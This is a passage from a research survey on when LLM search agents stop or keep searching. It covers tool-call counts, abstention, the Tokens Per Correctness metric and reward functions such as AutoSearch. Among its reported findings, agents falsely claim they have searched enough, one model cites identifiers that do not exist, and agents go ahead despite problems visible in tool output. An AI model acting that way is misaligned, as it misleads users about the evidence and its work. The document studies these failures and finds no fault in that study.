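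Difficulty with long contexts can't explain why some agents stop after one or two searches. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, Qwen3-32B usually stopped after one search, which returned at most 2,560 tokens of document text. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B summarized the search results for every agent, so the smaller models did not have to read long documents, but they still searched less. Qwen3.5-2B also had trouble navigating the knowledge graph, even though its input averaged only about 2,700 tokens per call.

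Long contexts could still matter in runs with dozens of searches, where earlier results fill most of the model's input. A larger model might keep track of more candidates and repeat itself less, but these studies do not separate that ability from other effects of size. In Liu and Zhu's study, gpt-oss-120b repeated nearly the same query in 5.0% of its consecutive searches, while the other five agents did so in at most 1.5%. Among those five, the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did so in only 0.4%.

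## Why do agents stop searching too soon?

Agents stop too soon for at least four reasons. Some answer from memory, some accept the first plausible candidate, some write tool calls that the program cannot run, and some give up on hard questions. A low call count doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the agent stopped too soon.

### Too little searching or just enough

A low tool-call count is a fault only if the agent lacked evidence when it stopped and more searching would have found it. Suppose two agents are asked when the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, and each searches once. The first can name the architect, Jørn Utzon, without searching. It searches for "Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize", retrieves a page on the 2003 award and answers "2003". The second searches for the whole question, retrieves pages on the building's opening in 1973 and the founding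 of the prize in 1979, and answers "1979".

The first agent searched efficiently. The second under-searched, because two more queries, one for the architect and one for his prize, would have given it the answer. If the collection had contained no page on Utzon's award, more searching could not have helped the second agent, and it should have abstained instead of answering "1979".

The number of searches doesn't show whether an agent stopped too soon. A single search was nearly enough in Sun and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, but it gave Qwen3-32B too little evidence on *BrowseComp-Plus*.

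*MetaRAG* uses a language model to judge whether an agent under-searched. The judge receives the evidence, the agent's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. Its instructions exclude reasoning errors, meaning cases where the evidence already supported the correct answer but the agent misread it or reasoned badly. However, the judge cannot check what another search would have returned.

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, tested this by making an agent continue searching after it had stopped. The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, splits a question into sub-questions and searches for each. Roh and Han took the facts needed for each answer from the benchmark's annotations and trained a second model to check whether the retrieved sentences supported them. If the agent stopped while any fact lacked support, they forced it to continue until it reached eight rounds or the checker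 found support for every fact.

| Share of all questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped with a fact missing | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Forced searching found all the missing facts | 29% | 31% | 15% |
| Net gain in exact match | 8.2 points | 2.7 points | 4.3 points |

The agent often stopped without all the evidence, but searching further found the rest in only some of those cases and corrected the answer in even fewer. On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 26.2 points on questions where the agent found the missing facts and by only 2.7 points where it didn't. Part of this difference may be because questions whose evidence is easy to find are also easier to answer.

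These figures probably overstate what forced searching would achieve on the web, because the agent searched only the paragraphs supplied with each question, which always included the ones needed to answer it. A separate 3-billion-parameter model wrote the scored answers from the retrieved text, so the gains measure the quality of the evidence more than the agent's use of it.

### Answering from memory

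Wu and colleagues connect under-searching to how accurately a model can judge which questions it can answer without searching. If it is wrongly confident in an answer, it may skip a search it needs. But skipping the search can be sensible for some questions. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, a set about facts that can change over time, but only 20.5% of Zhang and colleagues' questions about recent news. With search, it answered 60.5% of the news questions.

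A correct answer from memory may also be a lucky inference. One of the news questions asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock. Several models correctly answered the CIA without searching, apparently inferring it from the agency's history of covert operations abroad.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) measured how often models don't use their tools at all. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, and Jeong ran three models on 1,969 of them. Each model had up to ten rounds and could use ten tools for searching medical literature, clinical trial registries and scientific databases. The table also shows results on a harder set of 525 questions, drawn mainly from research agendas of health organizations.

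| Model | No tool call, 1,969 questions | No attempt, 1,969 questions | No tool call, harder set | No attempt, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 20.8% | 26.2% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31.3% | 0.8% | 62.3% | 62.3% |

DeepSeek-V4 made no tool calls on 31.3% of the 1,969 questions but failed to attempt an answer on only 0.8%, so it must have answered from memory in nearly all of its runs without tools. An average call count doesn't show how often a model makes no calls. GLM-5.1 had the highest average of the three models, at 12.6 calls per question, but made none on about a fifth of the questions.

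Citing sources from memory is particularly risky. About 15% of the paper and trial identifiers that GLM-5.1 cited did not exist, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. Most of the invented ones were clinical trial numbers that GLM-5.1 attributed to its training knowledge.

### Accepting the first plausible candidate

Some agents do search, but settle on an early result before checking the alternatives, as A.X-4.0 often did on the Korean questions. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CAVEAT* using simulated online shops, where they could see exactly how far each agent looked. The agents browse products instead of documents, but they also have to decide when they have seen enough. Each task sets requirements and preferences, such as the lightest laptop under $1,000, and exactly one product is the best match.

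The five hardest tasks each have 2,112 products spread over 88 result pages. When the shop listed products in a neutral order, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best one in 90.0% of runs. Li and colleagues then made the shop promote other products through sponsored slots, favorable rankings and other common sales techniques. Under these conditions, the model stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

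Neither the step limit nor a lack of ability explains these failures. The program allowed 250 steps, and no run reached that number. In the neutral listing, the best product was also not on the first page, so the model had shown that it could look further or use the shop's filters.

A smaller test suggests that a prominent position also changes how an agent judges a product. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot and left everything else the same. When the product was in its normal position, the agent looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

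An agent's claim that it has searched enough is poor evidence that it has. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 runs and found that successful agents searched more broadly, but agents in both successful and failed runs often said they had searched enough.

Further searching would often have found the best product. Li and colleagues had the model write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether its search was complete. On the hardest tasks, the model then chose the best product in 80.0% of runs. Written advice to search broadly and verify raised the figure to only 13.3%, although it lengthened runs nearly as much. With the checking tool alone, the model chose the best product in 66.7% of runs, partly because it searched more widely before using the tool. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap between the tool and the advice is large.

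Agents can also stop before checking a fact about a product they have already found. In another test, the search results showed only a base price, and the price of the version the user wanted was on the product's page. GPT-5.6-Terra bought an inferior product in 35 of 60 runs, and in all 35 it bought the one with the misleadingly low base price.

In document search, an agent can settle on a candidate too early and still make many calls. Liu and Zhu describe a task in which agents had to name the state bird of a US state, which they first had to identify from clues such as its population growth and the year its governor married. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India and reinterpreted the other clues to fit. After 38 searches, it answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another and reached the correct answer, Idaho's mountain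 bluebird, in 37 searches. The two call counts were nearly equal, so they didn't show that GLM 5.1 had stopped considering alternatives too soon.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes premature stopping as a recurring failure in research systems that use several agents. Its remedy is to define sufficient evidence for each research step before the search begins and have the agent continue until it meets those conditions.

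### Tool calls that the program cannot run

A model may try to search but write a request that the program cannot read. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, Kimi K2 Thinking made this error on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. DeepSeek models also made it often when the search limit was very low, so the error rate also depends on the program's rules.

Formatting errors could account for most of Kimi K2 Thinking's low score of 48.0%. If it got every question with a formatting error wrong, it must have answered about 86% of the others correctly, slightly more than DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's overall 84.5%. The 86% is an upper limit, because Kimi K2 Thinking may have recovered from some of the errors. The problem was not visible in its search count, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

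Rejected calls can even look like over-searching in a log. Liu and Zhu's program often rejected Tongyi DeepResearch's query format. The model seemed to repeat 4.8% of its queries, but the rate fell to 1.5% once Liu and Zhu excluded the rejected calls. A program that accepts the model's format would fix this problem, while encouraging the model to search more would not.

### Giving up on hard questions

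On Jeong's harder set, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 made no tool call on more than 60% of the questions, while Qwen3.6's rate barely changed. When DeepSeek-V4 skipped its tools on the larger set, it usually answered from memory. On the harder set, however, it made no tool call on 62.3% of the questions and gave no answer on the same share, so it probably declined most of the questions on which it did not search.

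This reverses the usual pattern, in which agents search longer on hard questions. When an agent gives up instead, its runs without a search include both easy questions it can answer from memory and hard ones it abandoned, so a low call count no longer suggests an easy question. If most of the abandoned questions count as wrong, that agent's accuracy may even rise with its number of calls, and searching would look helpful whether or not it was.

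It is unclear why the two models gave up. GLM-5.1 made no tool call on 43.9% of questions about medical AI and 10.5% of those about oncology. Jeong suggests that this happens more often where the biomedical databases return few results. But an agent that makes no calls hasn't seen any results, so it would have to predict from the question alone that a search would fail. The harder questions also come from different sources than most of the others, so their subject or wording may matter as well as their difficulty.

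It is also uncertain whether giving up lowered the models' scores. Because the questions have no known answers, Jeong grades each response against a checklist of facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge and claims to support with evidence. A model solves a question if it earns at least half of the weighted points. Of 657 questions that all three models had failed in an earlier round, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without them. It did no better with tools even on the criteria for citing real evidence.

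This comparison tests access to tools rather than their use. If GLM-5.1 did not use its tools on many of these questions either, both scores largely reflect answers given without a search, and comparing them tells us little about what searching would have added.

GPT-5.5 is a better test because, according to Jeong, it does not abandon its tools in this way. It solved 66.7% of the same questions with tools and 60.8% without them. If tools made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so searching probably helped GPT-5.5 a little, and the models that abandoned their tools may have missed a similar gain. Jeong concludes from the overlapping confidence intervals that tools gave no measurable advantage, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real.

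## Why do agents keep searching after it stops helping?

Agents often recognize that their search results are useless and keep searching anyway. They also search for answers that do not exist and for information that only the user has. Some late searches are worthwhile, though, because an agent that has found a likely answer may still need to check it.

### Questions without an answer

A search tool helps agents with answerable questions but can make them less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Xie and colleagues gave nine models their 1,188 questions with and without search, allowing up to ten searches per question. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%. The rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable half fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

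The unanswerable questions fall into three groups:

| Problem with the question | Example | Abstention without search | Abstention with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for most of the overall fall in abstention. Its abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. For most of these models, having a search tool did little to reduce abstention, but it rarely increased it.

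Xie and colleagues suggest that agents keep searching because documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention what nobody knows. An agent that finds no answer may therefore conclude that it has not searched hard enough. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The six models in this analysis abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer.

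Those two situations involve different questions, so the gap may partly reflect how obvious each question's problem was. As a more direct test, Xie and colleagues created artificial documents stating that the questions had no answer and added them to the collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points on average, perhaps because the retriever seldom ranked these documents highly.

They also raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and leveled off at a limit of about seven, while abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The average of the two rates was 57.4% without search, 59.9% with a limit of one, 60.9% with a limit of three, and between 59.9% and 60.8% at every higher limit. They treat the small dips at limits of 15 and 17 as a sign of harm, but changes of half a point on 1,188 questions could easily be chance. Higher limits did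 clearly raise the cost.

### Tokens Per Correctness

To measure that cost, Xie and colleagues introduce Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. If a model generates *g* tokens on a question, reads *x* tokens and makes *s* searches, the question costs *g* + λ*x* + μ*s*. The weight λ is 0.25, because reading a token typically costs a quarter as much as generating one, and μ is 500, so one search counts as 500 generated tokens.

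In an invented example, an agent answers ten questions. Without search, it generates 200 tokens and reads 400 per question, so each question counts as 200 + 0.25 × 400 = 300 tokens. It gets five right, so TPC is 3,000/5 = 600. With two searches per question, it generates 400 tokens and reads 4,400, so each question counts as 400 + 0.25 × 4,400 + 1,000 = 2,500 tokens. It now gets six right, so TPC is 25,000/6, or about 4,167. Searching adds one correct answer and raises the total by 22,000 tokens.

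For o4-mini, TPC rose from 722 without search to 3,527 with a limit of one search and 9,120 with a limit of 19. Only the trend is reliable, because o4-mini has a TPC of 7,490 with a limit of nine in this test but 1,020 with a limit of ten in the paper's main results.

TPC also seems to give searches too little weight. It counts each search as 500 tokens, but Xie and colleagues base that weight on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as 8,333 tokens.

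A rising TPC means that token use is growing faster than the number of correct responses. The extra searches can still help, as in the invented example, where they produced a sixth correct response. Whether that response is worth 22,000 tokens depends on what it is used for. Xie and colleagues note that long searches are easier to justify in medical diagnosis than in casual conversation.

They also counted unnecessary searches directly. For each question that a model handled correctly, they stopped the run at earlier points and checked whether the model would already have responded correctly. Six models averaged 0.62 searches on these questions when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about a quarter of a search per question. The measure leaves out questions that the models got wrong, which may account for much of the waste. Most models had their highest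 TPC on unanswerable questions that they tried to answer.

More reasoning also used more tokens without a clear benefit. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, but both changes are small enough to be chance. Because TPC counts reasoning tokens, its increase does not necessarily mean that o4-mini searched more.

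### Poor results and earlier questions

Poor search results can prolong a search because the agent keeps looking for what it needs. Xie and colleagues compared an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web pages that they had stripped of Wikipedia content. With C5, the average TPC of six models was 3.6 times as high (2,607 against 733), while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They conclude that the models searched much more when results were poor.

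That is plausible, but TPC also covers reading the results, so longer documents in C5 could explain part of the increase. The retriever test by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion more directly, since nine of their ten agents searched less with a better retriever, though usually only slightly.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also influence an agent. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same test question. When the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question. When they were unanswerable, its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly. The model seems to keep answering or declining as it did before. TPC rose with conversation length in both cases, presumably in part because the model had more text to read.

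### Staying with a source that has failed

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that failing to recognize useless results is rarely why an agent keeps searching. They gave each agent 300 HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, and allowed eight actions per question, including the final answer. In one condition, the search tool was broken and every result was a paragraph from an unrelated question. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result was useful. The original run continued without this question.

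The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. They were not simply calling everything useless, because all but one of the models in a follow-up check recognized most relevant paragraphs as useful on first seeing them. Yet after five useless results in a row, they seldom gave an answer:

| Model | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions the model then answered |
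|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed many correct answers because it kept searching. When the program made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. Without that intervention, it answered only one question, incorrectly, and ran out of actions on nearly all the others.

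The correct answers must have come mostly from the model's memory, since the tool had returned nothing relevant. The test also counted unanswered questions as wrong, so guessing could not lower the score. But the agent did not answer the other 170 questions correctly, and where a wrong answer is worse than none, it might do better to report that its search had failed.

Agents might also continue because they expect a later search to succeed. Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked three smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Only Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored answering.

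Some models kept using the broken tool even when they had a working one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a backup search tool and told the models to use it when the main one did not give useful results. By its fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5.0% of questions correctly with the main tool broken, compared with 49.7% when it worked.

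Real searches often return results that are on topic but unhelpful, and these are harder to dismiss than unrelated paragraphs. When the failed results were on topic, four open models still called 84% to 97% of them useless. After five useless results in a row, the models answered on 2% to 23% of questions. Persistence was therefore less extreme than with unrelated paragraphs, but still common.

### Stopping because of the evidence or the clock

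An agent that stops after many useless results may be responding to those results or only to the number of steps it has taken. If a tool fails from the start, useless results and steps increase together. Zhang, Wan and colleagues separate their effects by comparing runs at the same step.

Suppose an agent has seen five results. In some runs it judged all five useless, and in others it judged the latest one useless but an earlier one useful. If useless results make the agent stop searching, it should answer more often in the first group. Δ is the share of runs in the first group in which it answers, minus the same share in the second. If the shares are 40% and 10%, Δ is +0.30. An agent that always answers at a particular step has a Δ of zero, because both groups have taken the same number of steps.

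Without any help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four open models. A negative value can be sensible, because an agent that has already found a useful result has more to base an answer on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that accounted for earlier useful results. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result still lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points instead of raising it.

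They then told the models that they had eight actions, showed how many remained and explained that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three smaller models answered more often with the broken tool, but 51% to 79% of those answers came on the last possible action. When the limit rose to 16, their typical answer moved from the eighth action to the 16th. These are the results with the broken tool:

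| Model | Condition | Searches and lookups, limit of 8 | Searches and lookups, limit of 16 | Accuracy, limit of 8 | Accuracy, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated budget | 6.8 | 13.4 | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Enforced stop | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated budget | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Enforced stop | 5.1 | 5.2 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
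| Qwen3-8B | Stated budget | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Enforced stop | 5.1 | 5.5 | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Stated budget | 4.6 | 6.7 | 33.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Enforced stop | 5.0 | 5.0 | 26.7% | 29.0% |

The smaller models kept searching until the budget ran out and did not use their judgments of the results to decide whether another search was worthwhile. This was reasonable in terms of the score when searches carried no penalty, because another search might still return something useful. But the smaller models also used up the budget when each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point.

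Losing count of useless results doesn't explain the persistence either. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a running count of them to the conversation, Δ remained negative for all three smaller models. They also instructed the models to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this instruction at all, with Δ values of +0.09 and +0.08, respectively.

### An enforced stopping rule

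In the "enforced stop" condition, the program applied the same rule itself. Once the model had judged five results in a row useless, it could only give a final answer. As the table shows, doubling the limit hardly changed how many calls the models made. With the broken tool, however, both Qwen3 models were more accurate when told their budget than under the enforced stop.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over six conditions, in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. The enforced rule raised this average by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with leaving the models alone.

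Some of that gain came from just making the models answer. To test this, the program also applied the rule to random judgments with the same overall share of "useless". For Qwen2.5-7B, the real rule was 4.5 points ahead of the unaided model but only 1.1 points ahead of the random version. For Qwen3-8B, it was 2.6 points ahead of the unaided model and 2.1 points ahead of the random version.

The rule can also stop an agent just before searching would have helped. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose the threshold of five for tools that recovered after at most three failures. A search engine that needs more attempts would require a higher threshold.

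Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. In a smaller test of 100 questions with the broken tool, it answered 69 without any special instructions. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start than when the failures had begun at the third result. This suggests that it took account of how long the tool had been failing. Without the enforced rule, however, it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule took effect. The rule raised its accuracy with the broken tool from 40% to 51%.

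Thinking before each action did not give Qwen3-32B the same ability. With thinking turned on, it stopped searching and answered on 97% of questions when the tool was broken, up from 11%. But when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered on 47% of questions before seeing any real result, giving up on searches that would have worked.

A similar gap appears in tasks other than search. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as changing a flight. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and either decline the other or ask for clarification. Some problems became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead after seeing the problem in a tool's output. Models that could complete a task were no more likely to recognize when they shouldn't, so greater ability will not necessarily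 fix this failure.

The same paper describes a related benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), which makes some shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks impossible and measures how quickly agents stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues point out that this benchmark uses a fixed search budget. If agents know that budget, some may stop because they are running out of steps, not because they realize the task is impossible.

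### Searching when the user has the answer

When a question lacks context, the best next step is often to ask the user. An agent can find the capital of Georgia the country or Georgia the US state, but no number of searches will reveal which one the user meant.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built DiscoBench to test whether agents ask for clarification in such cases, and describe it in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. It contains 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities or errors. For example, a description may fit several people, or a question may ask for a ranking without naming the criterion. At each step, the agent can search, answer, or question a user simulated by another language model. If it asks about the right point, the simulated user gives it a clue.

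The researchers sorted each model's behavior at 146 ambiguous steps. Averaged over nine models, the success rates were:

| What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |

Asking works so well partly because the test's simulated user has a clue ready that resolves the ambiguity. Real users may not know the answer or may give an unclear one. Agents probably searched most on the most confusing ambiguities, which could explain the gap of less than five points between direct guessing and heavy searching, even if the searches did no harm. Still, heavy searching did not make up for failing to ask.

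Tao and colleagues argue that repeated searching often means the agent has noticed several candidates but is trying to resolve the uncertainty with the wrong tool. Agents were better at detecting false statements in a question than ambiguous descriptions. Search results can directly contradict a false statement, but when a description fits two people, the results for either person look correct.

Most models rarely asked for clarification. Without a reminder that questions might be ambiguous, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest accuracy, 43.1%, and asked 0.84 times per question, although the average question contained 2.2 ambiguities. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 times per question and got 12.3% right. Removing the ambiguities raised Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's accuracy to 71.4%, while removing the search tool instead lowered it to 2.4%. The agent needed to search, but searching could not replace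 the information missing from the question.

### Searching after finding the evidence

Agents also keep searching after they have found all the documents they need. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes a search agent trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. The paper examines 87 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions on which the original model and two trained versions all retrieved every needed document in both of their runs. All three made most of their searches after finding the last of these documents.

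The agents did the most extra searching in runs that ended in a wrong answer. In those runs, GLM 4.5 Air made an average of 134.0 more searches after retrieving the last document it needed, compared with 95.6 for the first trained version and 56.5 for the second. Accuracy on the 87 questions rose from 53% for GLM 4.5 Air to 64% for the first trained version and 71% for the second.

However, an agent can retrieve a document without recognizing the answer in it. GLM 4.5 Air got 47% of these runs wrong, and in many of them it presumably kept searching because it had missed the answer in documents it had already retrieved. The agents also saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, which do not always contain the relevant passage. The original model may therefore have had reason to continue in some runs, even with complete evidence recall.

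An agent that has found the right answer can also have good reason to keep searching. In one case in *KARL*, the trained agent had the correct answer at step 7 and made more than ten further searches. The developers found that agents in this position either check whether the candidate meets every condition in the question or look for more support before committing to it. Checking is sensible on BrowseComp-style questions because several candidates may meet some of the conditions, but only one meets them all.

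A check, like any extra search, is less useful when the agent's current answer is already very likely to be right. Searching again for a condition the agent has already confirmed adds almost nothing.

Insisting on complete verification can prevent an agent from answering at all. In one case, a question had five conditions, and GLM 4.5 Air used up its 200 steps trying to confirm them all. The trained agent answered after confirming most of them, in 57 steps on one attempt and seven on another.

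Agents can also stop searching too early. The trained agent gave up early more often than GLM 4.5 Air, and on one sports statistics question it stopped after 13 searches without an answer. It had retrieved the necessary figures but kept looking for a ready-made total instead of calculating one. On another question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable, while the trained agent continued and found the correct answer at step 155.

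## How do training and instructions change how much an agent searches?

Training can cut an agent's searches by almost half without lowering its accuracy, if the reward distinguishes needless searches from useful ones. Instructions are less precise. Models told to make fewer tool calls skip ones they need, and some models don't search less at all.

### Rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a search agent, those choices include whether to search, what to search for and when to answer.

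Wu and colleagues, in *Search Wisely*, describe the basic reward for Search-R1 as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize needless searches, because a right answer earns the same after six searches as after one. It therefore favors another search if there is even a small chance that the search will correct a mistake. Sun and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched little early in training and considerably more later.

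The simplest way to discourage unnecessary searches is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one, but this can teach an agent to give up on hard questions. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each search subtracts 0.1. The agent has a 5% chance of being right if it guesses now, or a 25% chance after three searches. The average reward is 0.05 for guessing and 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 for searching, so training would favor the guess even though searching makes a right answer five times as likely. If the penalty applied only to right answers, the average reward for searching would be 0.25 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.175, and the agent would learn to search.

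*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to search with text and images, tried two simple rewards. One cut the reward by 10% if the agent made any tool call, and the agent then searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge. The other added a point for using a tool, even when it wasn't needed, and the agent then called a tool on nearly every question and gave worse answers. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can also keep a model from trying its tools often enough to learn when they help.

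Newer reward functions penalize or reward searches only under certain conditions. *SAAS* penalizes searches only when the answer is fully correct. It penalizes every search if the model can answer the question without searching, and otherwise only searches beyond a minimum. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead encourages long searches, because an agent may have to try many wordings before a query works. Each tool call raises the answer's reward by 0.5%, up to 15% at 30 calls, but an answer with zero reward gets no bonus. For a right answer, even unnecessary calls among the first 30 raise the reward.

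Another method, OTC-PO, compares each attempt with the successful attempt that made the fewest tool calls on the same question. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this standard shifts as the model changes during training. Comparing attempts this way also can't reveal a needless search that every successful attempt contains, because finding one requires examining the individual steps within an attempt.

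### AutoSearch

A fixed-depth experiment in Sun and colleagues' *AutoSearch* suggested that each pairing of question and agent has a sufficient number of searches. During training, the agent drafts an answer after every search, using everything it has found so far. The sufficient depth, *t*c, is the number of searches it has made when a draft first matches the reference answer exactly.

The efficiency reward depends on that depth. Every search up to and including *t*c earns 0.4/*t*c − 0.05, and every later search loses 0.1. If no draft is right, each search earns 0.025, which encourages the agent to keep looking. A separate quality reward equals the improvement in F1 over the best earlier draft. The final answer earns 1 if it is right, plus 0.1 for the correct format. A badly formatted or repetitive search loses 0.05.

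In this invented run, the agent answers the question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House and the Pritzker Prize. It finds the architect with its first search and the prize with its second, then searches twice more to confirm the answer.

| Step | Draft or answer | Efficiency | Quality | Answer and format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 1980 (wrong) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
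| Search 2 | 2003 (right) | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Search 3 | 2003 (right) | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Search 4 | 2003 (right) | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Final answer | 2003 (right) | | | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Whole run | | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

The sufficient depth is two, so each of the first two searches earns 0.4/2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the agent had answered after the second search, it would have earned 2.40 instead of 2.20. Without the efficiency reward, both runs would have earned 2.10. (The paper's text penalizes all searches after the sufficient depth, as this example does, but its printed formula appears to exempt the last one.)

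The useful searches together earn 0.4 − 0.05*t*c. The agent earns 0.25 for efficiency on a question that needs three searches, not much less than the 0.35 it earns on a question that needs one. This avoids most of the pressure a flat penalty puts on hard questions. But because searches also earn a little when every draft is wrong, the agent doesn't learn from this reward to give up when searching can't supply an answer.

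Sun and colleagues compared AutoSearch with Search-R1, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model for both:

| Benchmark | Search-R1 exact match | AutoSearch exact match | Search-R1 searches | AutoSearch searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.6% | 47.6% | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| TriviaQA | 63.7% | 65.8% | 1.86 | 1.04 |
| PopQA | 45.7% | 46.3% | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 43.7% | 42.7% | 2.65 | 1.34 |
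| 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.7% | 43.6% | 3.15 | 1.58 |
| Bamboogle | 41.1% | 41.9% | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| Average | 46.8% | 48.0% | 2.36 | 1.27 |

AutoSearch made 46% fewer searches and was slightly more accurate on average. About two thirds of the accuracy gain comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, and accuracy fell by one point on HotpotQA. The drop in searches is much clearer, since it appears on every benchmark.

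The two agents differ in more than the penalty for extra searches, so Sun and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter version with parts of the reward removed one at a time. Without the efficiency reward, average searches rose from 1.36 to 3.28 and exact match fell from 44.3% to 43.3%. Without the quality reward, the agent searched less and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 50.5 to 43.2. The quality reward seems to keep the agent from stopping too soon.

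These results cover only short searches, because training limited all the text in a run to 4,096 tokens. They don't show whether the method would work for agents that search dozens of times.

### Confident searches

*Search Wisely* bases the reward partly on the model's confidence instead of penalizing search calls. An attempt that searches gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the model was confident in its queries, and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues measure confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its queries, which must exceed 0.4. An attempt that doesn't search gets 1 if the answer is right.

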